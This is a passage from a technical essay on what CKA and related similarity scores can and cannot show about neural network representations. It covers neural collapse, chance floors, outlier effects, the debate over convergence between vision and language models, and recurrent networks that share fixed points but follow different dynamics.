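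*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) proves a result of this kind for nonlinear networks. Without input injection, which the paper calls "recall", the fixed points are the solutions of $f(h) - h = 0$, a system with as many equations as unknowns. For smooth networks, under a mild technical condition, these equations are independent at every solution for almost all settings of the weights, so the fixed points are isolated and do not form continuous curves or surfaces. There are at most countably many fixed points, and only finitely many if normalisation keeps the state within a bounded region. The input can only determine which of these points the state reaches.

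This doesn't mean that every input ends in the same state. That would happen if the update rule brought all states closer together, since such a rule has exactly one fixed point. Otherwise there may be several, each attracting its own set of starting states. The theorem also describes only the limit, which may take many steps to approach. Along a direction that contracts by a factor of 0.999 per step, half of the difference between two inputs remains after almost 700 steps, and recurrent networks can use such slow directions as memory.

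Labovich's second result is about training. Near an attracting fixed point without recall, the derivative of the final state with respect to the input shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Training therefore gets very little information about how to send different inputs to different fixed points. With recall, the derivative approaches

$$\frac{dh^*}{dx} = \left(I - \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x},$$

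which needn't be zero, so the fixed point can vary smoothly with the input.

Labovich then trained small looped transformers on chess, sudoku and prefix sums (running totals over a string of bits). The prefix-sum models were trained on 32-bit strings and tested on 512-bit strings. Models without recall scored 0% on the longer strings in every configuration, while the best models with recall solved the task. On chess and sudoku, some models without recall had reasonable accuracy on problems like those in training, but they never came close to the models with recall on harder problems.

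Labovich argues that the fixed points depend on the size of the state, so what a model learned about reaching the right one at 32 bits doesn't carry over to 512. That seems plausible, since the chess and sudoku boards stayed the same size, but three tasks are too few to establish it. Recall also wasn't enough for good results. Normalising the output of each pass added 13 points to the best score on sudoku and 4.5 on chess.

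Blayney and colleagues tested injection and normalisation together in untrained 12-layer models. With injection, the models settled under two of the three normalisation schemes. Without it, they appeared to settle only under pre-norm, which rescales each layer's input but not the running state. This is the case described earlier, in which a growing state makes cosines look converged. Blayney and colleagues call this fixed point degenerate because all layers of the block share it.

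States can be the same across layers and still differ between inputs, so the experiment isn't evidence that the models merged their inputs. Linear CKA couldn't show whether they did, because it ignores the overall size of the differences between inputs.

### Each class shrinks to one point

A network with only a few fixed points sorts its inputs into groups and makes the members of each group identical. Long training has a similar effect on the last layer of a classifier, with the classes as the groups. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named this neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, further training pulls the last-layer features of each class towards the class average. The class averages also become equally far from the overall average and equally far from each other.

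Suppose that there are $C$ classes with the same number of examples, and that collapse is complete. Let $s$ be the length of each class average after centring. The $C$ averages add up to zero, so equal spacing forces the cosine between any two of them to be $-1/(C-1)$. The centred Gram matrix then has only two kinds of entry:

$$(K_c)_{ij} = \begin{cases} s^2 & \text{if inputs } i \text{ and } j \text{ have the same label,}\\[2pt] -\dfrac{s^2}{C-1} & \text{if they have different labels.}\end{cases}$$

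Only $s^2$ depends on the network here, and it cancels in CKA. Any two fully collapsed networks therefore score 1 on the same labelled examples, whatever features they used to tell the classes apart. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (Gawade, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same structure as a projection onto the centred labels, which has rank $C - 1$, so with ten classes the rank is nine even if the layer has thousands of units.

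Take two cats and two dogs, in that order. One network has a single unit, with activations $(3, 3, 1, 1)$. The other has three units, and gives both cats the activations $(0, 2, 5)$ and both dogs $(4, 2, 1)$. After centring, the first network has the cats at $1$ and the dogs at $-1$, while the second has them at $(-2, 0, 2)$ and $(2, 0, -2)$. The Gram matrices are

$$K_c = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&-1&-1\\ 1&1&-1&-1\\ -1&-1&1&1\\ -1&-1&1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad L_c = 8\,K_c.$$

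The entry-by-entry products add up to 128 and the lengths are 4 and 32, so CKA is $128/(4 \times 32) = 1$. One network may have separated the animals by the shape of their ears and the other by the texture of their fur, but we could not tell this from the matrices.

Changing the kernel doesn't change the score as long as the new kernel depends only on distance. Inputs of the same class are at distance 0, and inputs of different classes are at one common distance $D$, so the kernel matrix contains just two values, $k(0)$ and $k(D)$. Centring leaves the same label pattern multiplied by $k(0) - k(D)$, and CKA is 1 at any bandwidth for which the two values differ. In the first network above, a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 1 gives 1 within a class and 0.135 between classes, and centring turns these into 0.432 and −0.432.

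Both kinds of fixed point can occur in the same model. The features of a deep equilibrium model are themselves fixed points. In *Understanding Representation of Deep Equilibrium Models from Neural Collapse Perspective*, Sun and Shi (2024) proved that at the minimum of the training loss, on balanced data, these features collapse by class just as they do in ordinary networks. The proof treats the model as linear, but their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images support the result. A deep equilibrium model and an ordinary network without a loop could therefore have the same centred Gram matrix up to scale.

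### How complete is the collapse?

The derivation assumes complete collapse, which real networks only approach, and mainly in the last layer and on the training data.

Earlier layers retain more variation within classes than later ones. Gawade and colleagues measure collapse by dividing the variance within classes by the variance between them. In their theory of deep linear networks, each layer multiplies this ratio by the same factor below 1, so the ratio falls geometrically with depth, much as the distance to a fixed point can shrink geometrically with each step. The result assumes strong symmetry in the data. In trained linear networks, the ratio fell more slowly over the first few layers and then followed the predicted pattern.

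Features of new inputs can also vary more within a class than features of training inputs. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, bound the gap between within-class variance on the training set and within-class variance over all possible inputs. They also show that features can collapse long after a network has fitted its training data, so perfect training accuracy doesn't imply that collapse has happened. The delay depends on weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

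Sun and Shi find that when class sizes are unequal, examples still converge to their class average, but the averages are no longer equally spaced, and small classes can end up close together. If two networks arrange the class averages differently, CKA will be below 1. The score then contains information about the networks, but only about how they arrange the classes.

Even incomplete collapse can push the score up a long way. Consider ten balanced classes with equally spaced averages, and suppose that only half of the variance is between classes. The other half is within classes, spread evenly over 100 dimensions at right angles to the class averages. Now take two such networks that agree on the classes but whose within-class variation is completely unrelated. With many thousands of inputs, CKA is about

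$$\frac{9}{9 + 100 \times 0.09^2} = 0.917.$$

The between-class half of the variance occupies nine dimensions with a variance of 1 each, in suitable units, while the within-class half occupies 100 dimensions with 0.09 each. CKA squares these variances, so variance concentrated in a few dimensions counts for far more than the same amount spread across many.

### What happens with only dogs?

*Dogs aren't Cars*, a 2026 paper on vision models, argues that this happens in practice and that CKA over many categories mostly measures shared competence at the task. The paper grew out of two winning entries to a challenge held by Re-Align, a workshop on representational alignment. One track asked for the 1,000 images on which a fixed set of about 141 vision models disagreed most, and the other asked for the 20 models that agreed most. The organisers scored both tracks by mean CKA over pairs of models.

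Re-Align's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* describes the image entry. It splits each representation matrix into class averages $M$ and deviations from them $W$, so that the centred Gram matrix is

$$K_c = H(MM^\top + MW^\top + WM^\top + WW^\top)H.$$

When the images show dogs, cars and furniture, the first term dominates, and it is similar across competent classifiers. If every image belongs to one category, all rows of $M$ are the same, so centring removes them and leaves only $HWW^\top H$.

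The entrants therefore started from 6,250 ImageNet photographs of 118 dog breeds and 7 wild relatives such as wolves, and searched for the 1,000 on which 25 stand-in models disagreed most. On the full set of models, mean CKA was 0.446, the lowest in the track when the entrants reported it in February 2026. An entry in 72nd place had 0.607.

These figures support the argument but can't show how much of the drop comes from using dogs, because the search chose images for their disagreement. A search through mixed categories would have lowered the score too. A random sample of dogs would be a better comparison for a random sample of all categories.

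The paper also says that restricting the images to dogs removes the categorical signal entirely. This is too strong, because breeds are also categories, and ImageNet classifiers learn to distinguish them. If the models had fully collapsed on these images, each breed would sit at its own point, equally far from all the others, and CKA would still be 1. The low score therefore suggests that the models are far from complete collapse on these images, which come from the validation set rather than the training set.

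The model-selection entry, Re-Align's *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph*, reports that the entrants expected vision transformers to agree most because they share an architecture. A search over all the models instead chose 20 small, mostly convolutional networks, with a mean CKA of 0.759 on the organisers' images. On the entrants' own two test sets, the small networks scored 0.675 and 0.649, and a selection of only vision transformers scored 0.493 and 0.392.

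*Dogs aren't Cars* attributes this to capacity, arguing that small networks can represent little beyond what the task requires and so end up alike. That is a reasonable guess, but the winning networks are also similar in design, and nobody varied size while holding design fixed. A rival entry, Re-Align's *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment*, reached 0.729 with a different group of mostly convolutional networks and credited their shared architecture.

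Independent evidence indicates that high scores can reflect coarse agreement. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) compares image models with text models, using photographs and their captions. Replacing every caption with a similar one from another photograph left most of the CKA margin intact, although human annotators judged most of the replacements wrong. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, also warn that similarity on one dataset needn't carry over to another. A CKA value should therefore always come with a description of the inputs and the number of categories they cover.

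### Checking for lost differences

Three measurements can detect these losses, and all are easy to compute from the Gram matrix and the labels. The spread between inputs, $\mathrm{tr}(K_c)/n$, is the average squared distance of their representations from the mean. The effective rank, $(\mathrm{tr}\,K_c)^2/\|K_c\|_F^2$, is roughly the number of dimensions along which the representations vary. The within-class ratio is the collapse measure that Gawade and colleagues use. Kothapalli and Tirer (2024) show in *Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?* how to compute this ratio from any kernel, so it can be used with Gaussian CKA too.

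None of them is enough on its own. Suppose the earlier example of two cats and two dogs now has two units. The first unit separates the species, with centred values $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, and the second separates the animals within each species, with centred values $(1, -1, 1, -1)$. In one network the values of both units halve at every step, while in the other only the second unit's values shrink.

| Measurement | Step 0, both networks | Step 10, both units shrink | Step 10, only the second shrinks |
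|---|---|---|---|
| CKA with the next step | 1 or 0.857 | 1 | 1.000 |
| CKA with step 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.707 |
| Spread | 2 | 0.0000019 | 1.000 |
| Effective rank | 2 | 2 | 1.000 |
| Within-class ratio | 1 | 1 | 0.00000095 |

Only the spread changes when both units shrink. If the network instead merges the animals within each species, the spread only halves, but the effective rank falls to $C - 1 = 1$ and the within-class ratio falls nearly to zero.

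The spread needs a reference value, because states can differ by a small absolute amount and still be easy to tell apart. One option is the squared length of the average state, which also works when the state grows from pass to pass. Another is the noise level. In exact arithmetic, shrinking all differences by a constant factor loses no information, because a later layer could multiply them back up. Sakamoto and Sato therefore add a little Gaussian noise and prove that the information a representation retains about its input, beyond the label, is at most the within-class variance divided by $2\sigma^2$. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and both it and the variance are measured relative to the largest feature length. For $\sigma = 0.01$, the bound is 0.5 nats (about 0.7 bits) at a variance of $10^{-4}$, and a hundredth of that at $10^{-6}$.

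The effective rank depends on which states are used as the rows of the matrix. Blayney and colleagues track a related quantity, an entropy that measures how compressed the states are, and average it over input sequences. Measuring within each sequence can show that the states of a sentence's tokens are becoming alike. To find out whether different sentences end in the same state, a researcher needs a matrix with one row per sentence, such as the state at its last token.

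To compare two networks, we can subtract each class's average instead of the overall average and compute CKA on what remains. This score measures only how well the networks agree on the differences between inputs of the same class. When each class has almost collapsed to a single point, the score becomes a ratio of very small numbers, so it helps to report the within-class ratio next to it.

Another option is to shuffle one network's inputs within each class and recompute ordinary CKA. This resembles the caption swap in *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*, which recommends such a test for claims about alignment. If the score barely changes, it came mostly from the categories. In the ten-class example, two identical networks would score 1 before the shuffle and about 0.917 after it, so agreement on individual inputs accounts for less than a tenth of the score.

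## What does a high score between two different networks establish?

Shuffling one network's inputs within each class shows how much of a score comes from the classes. Shuffling them across the whole dataset breaks every link between the two representations, but CKA still doesn't fall to zero, and in wide layers it can stay high. A high score can also come from a shared architecture or a few unusual inputs.

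### The score of two unrelated networks

We can calculate the floor exactly. If we average the second network's centred Gram matrix $L_c$ over all possible shuffles, every input ends up equally similar to every other, and the average is $\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,L_c}{n-1}H$. Multiplying this entry by entry with $K_c$ and adding up gives $\mathrm{tr}\,K_c\,\mathrm{tr}\,L_c/(n-1)$. Shuffling doesn't change the lengths of the matrices, so the average score is

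$$\text{floor} = \frac{\sqrt{R_K R_L}}{n-1},$$

where $R_K$ and $R_L$ are the effective ranks of the two representations, computed from their Gram matrices as before. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give this formula and note that statisticians already knew it for an older measure that coincides with linear CKA.

With 1,000 inputs and an effective rank of 10 in both networks, the floor, meaning the score expected from unrelated networks, is 0.01. With an effective rank of 300, it is 0.30. For noise with $n$ inputs and $p$ independent units of equal variance, the effective rank is about $np/(n+p)$ and the floor is about $p/(n+p)$. Two unrelated noise layers with 1,000 units each therefore score about 0.5 on 1,000 inputs, and two with 8,000 units each score about 0.89. Trained layers usually vary along far fewer directions than they have units, so their floors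 are lower, but the floor has to be measured for each pair of layers.

Debiased CKA, which uses the corrected HSIC with zeros on the diagonals, removes the floor. Its average over shuffles is exactly zero, and its spread is about 0.0014 for 1,000 inputs, according to a formula from Shi and colleagues. The correction removes only chance agreement, so two fully collapsed ten-class networks still score 1, even though their floor is just 0.009 on 1,000 inputs.

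The floor is highest when there are very few inputs. In *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, Mitra and Kumar (2026) ran the language model Mistral-7B on English sentences and their French or German translations. They matched tokens spelled the same in both languages, kept sentence pairs with at least three such tokens, and computed CKA over the matched tokens. The mean score was 0.9997 for both language pairs. They call this "essentially saturating" and interpret it as genuine convergence between languages.

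Three random points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the width of Mistral-7B's layers, are almost equally far apart. Two unrelated sets of three such points therefore have an average CKA of about 0.9995. For sets of ten points, the average is 0.998. Real activations are less evenly spread than random points, which lowers the score expected from unrelated sets, but a single token with a huge activation in both languages would raise the score again. We would need the score for tokens from unrelated sentences to know whether 0.9997 is evidence that the model represents French and English similarly.

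Other scores in the same paper also suggest caution. CodeLlama-13B scores 0.997 between Python and three other programming languages, while the smaller CodeLlama-7B scores 0.65. Two models from the same family are unlikely to differ that much in how well they relate programming languages, and a few dominant tokens in the larger model seem a more likely explanation. Mitra and Kumar's main result doesn't depend on any of this because it concerns a different score, the cosine between averaged activations, which they show rises with sentence length.

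### Untrained networks can score higher than trained ones

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. It measured CKA on the activations at the last token of each problem and averaged the scores over all 91 pairs of models. The average was 0.612 for the trained models and 0.864 for untrained versions with random weights. Overlap between nearest neighbours was also higher for the untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435 for the trained ones.

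A random layer roughly preserves the similarities between its inputs, so two untrained transformers that read the same text probably arrange their representations of it in much the same way. Usama and Chang conclude that a substantial part of the similarity between trained models comes from their architecture. We therefore can't attribute a score of 0.612 to learning without further evidence. We also can't determine from this result how much of the score comes from architecture, because training could have removed most of the original similarity and added some of its own.

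They also found higher CKA on the 201 problems that at most four models solved (0.897) than on the 224 that at least ten solved (0.830). Adding two models with about 70 billion parameters barely changed this gap. Pairs of models were also more similar when they gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same answer (0.906). If high CKA meant that models had found the same correct way to solve a problem, we would expect the opposite of both results.

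Their explanation is that models spread their attention widely over a hard problem, which makes their activations less distinctive. In the six models they checked, attention was more diffuse on problems that fewer models solved, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.48, but this is only a correlation. Similarity was higher on hard problems by 0.110 in science, 0.084 on misconceptions and only 0.007 in common sense, and it was lower by 0.122 in maths. These four gaps average 0.02, well below the overall gap of 0.067, so part of the overall gap may come from hard and easy problems having a different mix of subjects.

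The stage of processing made a much larger difference. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. An average over all layers would hide this drop, and a high score from early layers would be little evidence of how the models arrive at their answers.

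Smaller experiments had similar results. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* compared small transformers with two kinds of recurrent network and found moderate CKA between architectures even on tasks where all of them performed near chance. An earlier paper, *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022), compared three image networks: one trained normally, one trained to memorise random labels, and one untrained. Their early layers had relatively high CKA with one another, although the filters looked completely different and weren't equally useful for classifying images.

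### A few directions or a single input

Even when a score is well above its floor, the agreement may be narrow. Write each centred Gram matrix as a sum over its principal directions, with variances $\lambda_i$ and unit vectors $u_i$ for one network, and $\mu_j$ and $v_j$ for the other. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i \cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}.$$

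*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) points out that CCA uses the same squared overlaps as CKA but doesn't weight them by variance. The weights strongly affect the score. Suppose a layer has 10 directions with a variance of 100 and 758 directions with a variance of 1. Deleting the 758 low-variance directions removes 43% of the total variance, but CKA between the original layer and what remains is 0.996.

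*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) addressed this problem by proposing to test similarity scores as one would test a medical diagnosis. A score should be specific, so it shouldn't change with differences that don't matter, such as the random starting weights. It should also be sensitive to changes that damage what a network can do.

To test sensitivity, they deleted the principal directions of the last layer of the language model BERT one at a time, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they trained a simple classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the directions that remained. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the typical difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random starts.

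| Score | Share of directions deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The classifier started at 80% accuracy, and chance was 50%, so CKA detected the damage only after the classifier had lost more than half of its accuracy above chance. Projection-weighted CCA was the most sensitive measure, but it failed the specificity test because a new random initialization changed it more than moving several layers up or down the network. The Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation as close as possible to the other and measures the remaining distance, did reasonably well on both tests.

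These experiments used models that are now small and old, and later comparisons did not all rank the scores the same way. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes one study in which the Procrustes distance tracked changes in behaviour better than CKA, and another in which both did better than CCA. The effect of dominant directions can also be mild. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared vision models with human brain scans. CKA gave a higher visual area higher scores than RSA did, and early visual areas lower scores, but the two measures had a correlation of 0.91 across brain areas.

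An input with an extreme activation adds its own dominant direction to a representation. Davari and colleagues showed that if we copy a representation and move one typical input far away in the copy, CKA between the original and the copy approaches $\sqrt{R}/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $R$ is the effective rank of the original. With 10,000 inputs and an effective rank of 25, the limit is 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 inputs haven't moved. The input has to move very far for CKA to get near this limit, so this extreme case is unlikely in practice.

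An outlier that two networks share can raise CKA even when their representations are otherwise unrelated. For example, two unrelated representations of 1,000 inputs, each with an effective rank of 100, have a CKA of 0.1. If the same input is then moved 20 times as far from the average as a typical input in both networks, CKA rises to about 0.95. Comparing with shuffled inputs would not expose the problem, because the outlier also reduces the effective rank and lowers the score for shuffled inputs to about 0.01. An easy check is to remove the few inputs with the longest activations and compute CKA again. Davari and colleagues mention a real case, in which Nguyen and colleagues traced the high CKA among the later layers of very large image networks to a few dominant images.

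Davari and colleagues then showed that a network can have almost any pattern of CKA scores with little change in accuracy. They took an image classifier with 85.9% accuracy and trained it further to keep its outputs the same while bringing the CKA between each pair of layers to a chosen value. Accuracy was 85.5% after they raised the similarity between all layers, and 85.4% after they lowered it. They also made the table of scores look like a Christmas tree, a carrot and a goblin, all with accuracy above 85%. In a network whose scores they had raised, the representations of a set of inputs from one class had moved away from all the others.

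Nobody trains networks like this in ordinary work, and Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to discredit earlier results based on CKA. They showed that a network's behaviour doesn't determine its CKA scores, which matters most for models whose training we don't know or control.

### Do capable models converge on one representation?

The dispute over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis centres on the floor, the score that even unrelated representations get. Part of the evidence that models grow more alike was that CKA between vision models and language models rises as the language models become more capable. But larger models have wider layers, which raise the floor. They also have more layers, so researchers pick the best match from more pairs, and its score can be higher by chance.

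Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects at once. They used 1,024 images with captions and 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. For each pair, they repeatedly shuffled the inputs of one model, using the same shuffle in all of its layers, and recorded the highest CKA over all pairs of layers each time. The 95th percentile of these shuffled maxima, $\tau$, became the new zero:

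$$s_{\text{calibrated}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right).$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.2, and a perfect score stays at 1. After this calibration, the correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for the Procrustes distance. The overlap between each input's ten nearest neighbours kept a correlation of about 0.85. The floor for this overlap is only 10/1,023, or about 0.01, and doesn't depend on the width of the layers. Gröger and colleagues therefore limit the hypothesis to nearest neighbours.

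Shi and colleagues reply that the calibration itself can remove a real trend. The shuffled maximum mostly comes from whichever layers have the highest floor, and these need not be the layers with the highest real score. A made-up example shows the problem, treating $\tau$ as equal to the highest floor:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score, at a middle layer | 0.30 | 0.40 |
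| Floor at that layer | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Highest floor, at another layer | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Calibrated maximum | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Calibrated score at the middle layer alone | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The larger model shows higher agreement at the layer that matters, but its calibrated maximum is lower because another layer has a high effective rank.

Shi and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by comparing 17 vision models with four families of language models. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between CKA and the size of the language model, averaged over the vision models.

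| Language models | Parameters | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the highest floor grew at least as fast as the original score. In Pythia, the score grew by 0.024 for each doubling in model size while the highest floor grew by 0.0063, and the trend remained after calibration. Shi and colleagues also used this explanation to predict, from the original scores and each model's own activations, which of two Pythia models would score higher after calibration. They could make a prediction in 352 of 357 comparisons, and all 352 were right. When they calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, either halfway through the language model or at its end, the trend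 kept its original sign in all four families.

This is a good argument against treating the missing trend as evidence against convergence, but it isn't strong evidence for convergence. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families have only three sizes each, so even a perfect ordering could easily happen by chance. Shi and colleagues also expected the LLaMA-1 trend to survive when they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but it fell to −0.88.

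The trends also depend on how the activations are prepared. The original work on the hypothesis clipped extreme activation values and then scaled each activation vector to the same length. With this preparation, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. When Shi and colleagues scaled the vectors without clipping, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. A few extreme values can reverse both trends, including the one that remained after calibration. Shi and colleagues say that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right to me given their numbers.

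A third group disagrees about what "global" should mean. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) joins all the inputs in each model using links with the smallest possible total length, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts how many links two models share. After calibration, this overlap still rose with model capacity. The trend flattened when the lengths of the shared links also had to match, and the same happened with nearest neighbours. The paper concludes that models agree on which inputs are related, locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

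The global half of this conclusion is weaker than it looks. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The remaining links, which connect separate groups of neighbours, matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but the amount of matching showed no clear trend with model size.

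### Equal function with a low score

Low scores are no easier to interpret. Suppose two networks both compute the same two uncorrelated quantities. The first network has 100 identical units for the first quantity and one unit for the second, while the second network has one unit for the first quantity and 100 for the second. The next layer divides the weights from the copied units by 100, so both networks produce exactly the same outputs. Copying a unit 100 times multiplies its contribution to the Gram matrix by 100, and CKA is

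$$\frac{100 \times 1 + 1 \times 100}{100^2 + 1^2} = 0.02.$$

Adding more copies brings the score as close to zero as we like. A simple precaution is to check whether linear regression can predict each network's activations from the other's. Copied units don't affect this check.

Regression also helps when irrelevant noise suppresses CKA. In the calculation from *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, the network with added noise still predicts the clean one perfectly, because the noise is in separate units. The clean network explains only about $k/P$ of the variance in the noisy one, or 1% for a signal with 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs. CKA gives the same value in both directions, so it can't show that one network contains everything in the other. The paper's aim was to train recurrent networks to solve a task in new ways, and a penalty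 on CKA would have let them keep the old solution and lower the score by adding irrelevant activity.

Moving whole groups of inputs can have a similar effect. Davari and colleagues moved one class further from the others in the last hidden layer of an image classifier, in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered layers quickly dropped towards 0, while a single linear classifier still classified both versions with more than 90% accuracy.

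Ordinary training can also produce networks that compute the same function with different representations, though the differences may be much smaller. Shi and colleagues studied linear autoencoders, which compress their inputs and then reconstruct them. One layer can stretch the representation if the next layer undoes the stretching, so the best solution isn't unique. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs of runs at any finite sample size reached a CKA of 0.99, and more training data didn't help. With weight decay, which favours one particular amount of stretching, runs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples onwards. Recurrent networks can also have the same dynamics but different geometry.

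### Reading a score with and without a baseline

Even without a baseline, a linear CKA of exactly 1 means that, on the inputs tested, the centred activations of one network are a rotated and uniformly scaled copy of the other's, apart from any units that never vary. It doesn't determine what later layers do with those activations. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) constructs two tasks that have identical representations, and therefore a CKA of 1, but whose errors fall on separate outputs. Its measure of whether the two tasks depend on the same output weights is 0. Comparing a single task with itself also gives a CKA of 1, but the measure is then 1, so it can't be calculated from CKA alone.

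A score below 1 establishes very little by itself. A CKA of 0.6 could be what two unrelated wide layers would get on a small sample, or it could reflect strong agreement between two narrow layers. If the score is clearly above the scores for shuffled inputs, the two networks share some information about individual inputs or their categories, but this doesn't show where that information came from.

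Untrained copies of both networks provide a stricter comparison. If the trained pair scores well above the untrained pair on the same layers and inputs, training has made the representations more alike. If it scores lower, as in the experiment by Usama and Chang, we can't tell from the scores whether the networks learned the same thing.

Two copies of one architecture, trained from different random starts, rarely score exactly 1, so their score is a better standard for "the same" than 1. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* includes such copies and reports a normalised index of convergence alongside the CKA scores. On a task with nested brackets, the index was 0.90 between the two kinds of recurrent network and 0.55 to 0.68 between recurrent networks and transformers. The transformers also performed substantially worse overall, so some of that difference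 may come from how well the networks had learned the tasks.

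## What can two networks with identical final states still differ in?

If two networks settle in identical states for every input, their update rules must agree at those states, but they can differ everywhere else, including along the whole path to each fixed point.

It is easy to make new rules with the same fixed points. Given any rule $F$, let a second rule move only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way:

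$$G(h, x) = h + \alpha\,\big(F(h, x) - h\big).$$

For any nonzero $\alpha$, the second rule leaves a state unchanged exactly when $F(h,x) = h$, so the fixed points don't depend on $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each step moves the state a tenth as far as applying $F$ would.

### Three systems, one set of final states

Let $h^*(x)$ assign a two-dimensional state to each input, and let $A$ be a $2 \times 2$ matrix in the rule

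$$h_{t+1} = A\,h_t + (I - A)\,h^*(x).$$

If $h_t$ equals $h^*(x)$, then so does $h_{t+1}$, whatever $A$ is. Subtracting $h^*(x)$ from both sides and repeating the step gives

$$h_t - h^*(x) = A^t\,\big(h_0 - h^*(x)\big),$$

so $A$ alone governs the approach. The fast system below has $A = 0.5\,I$, the slow one has $A = 0.95\,I$, and the spiral has 0.9 times a rotation by 30°. All three reach $h^*(x)$ from any start, so CKA between their final states is exactly 1. The table follows one input with $h^* = (1, 0)$ and a start at $(0, 0)$.

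| | Fast | Slow | Spiral |
|---|---|---|---|
| State at step 3 | (0.875, 0) | (0.143, 0) | (1, −0.729) |
| State at step 6 | (0.984, 0) | (0.265, 0) | (1.531, 0) |
| Steps until 1% of the distance remains | 7 | 90 | 44 |
| Total length of the path | 1 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Share of a single push left after 10 steps | 0.1% | 60% | 35% |
| Final shift under a constant push of 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The fast and slow systems travel along the same straight line, but the slow one takes 13 times as many steps. The spiral overshoots and is 53% too far out at step 6. It also recovers from a single push much more slowly than the fast system. A constant push, however, shifts the spiral and the fast system by almost the same amount, because the spiral's rotation turns earlier pushes around until they partly cancel later ones. The same constant push shifts the slow system ten times as far.

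Linear CKA would not detect any of these differences even if we recorded every step. If all inputs start from one common state, centring removes the part of $h_t$ that comes from the start and leaves $(I - A^t)\,h^*(x)$. For these three matrices, $I - A^t$ only rotates and scales, so the score between any two of the systems is 1 at every step after the start. A less symmetrical $A$ would lower the scores at intermediate steps, but not the score between final states.

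Two networks with identical states can also respond differently to training. Huang and colleagues use a one-dimensional version of the example, $z_{t+1} = a z_t + (1-a)e$, where $e$ is the input after the first layers have processed it. Starting from zero, the state after $T$ steps is $(1 - a^T)\,e$. When $e = 0$, the state stays at zero for any $a$. But if training changes a weight that affects $e$, the state after five steps moves by 97% of the change in $e$ for $a = 0.5$, but only 23% for $a = 0.95$.

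### The same layout of fixed points in a different shape

CKA can also be low between networks whose fixed points do the same job. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks on three tasks from neuroscience. In the first, a memory task, the network receives three streams of occasional pulses, each +1 or −1, and must keep reporting the last pulse in each stream. In the second, it receives a number and must produce a sine wave of the corresponding frequency. In the third, it receives two noisy signals and a cue indicating which one to add up over time.

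For each task, the researchers combined four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty, and trained each combination from 30 different random starts, for a total of 2,880 networks. They compared the geometry of the networks' states using SVCCA, a form of CCA that first discards the directions with the least variance, and then repeated the comparison with CKA. Under both measures, networks with the same architecture clustered together, although all the networks had learned their task well.

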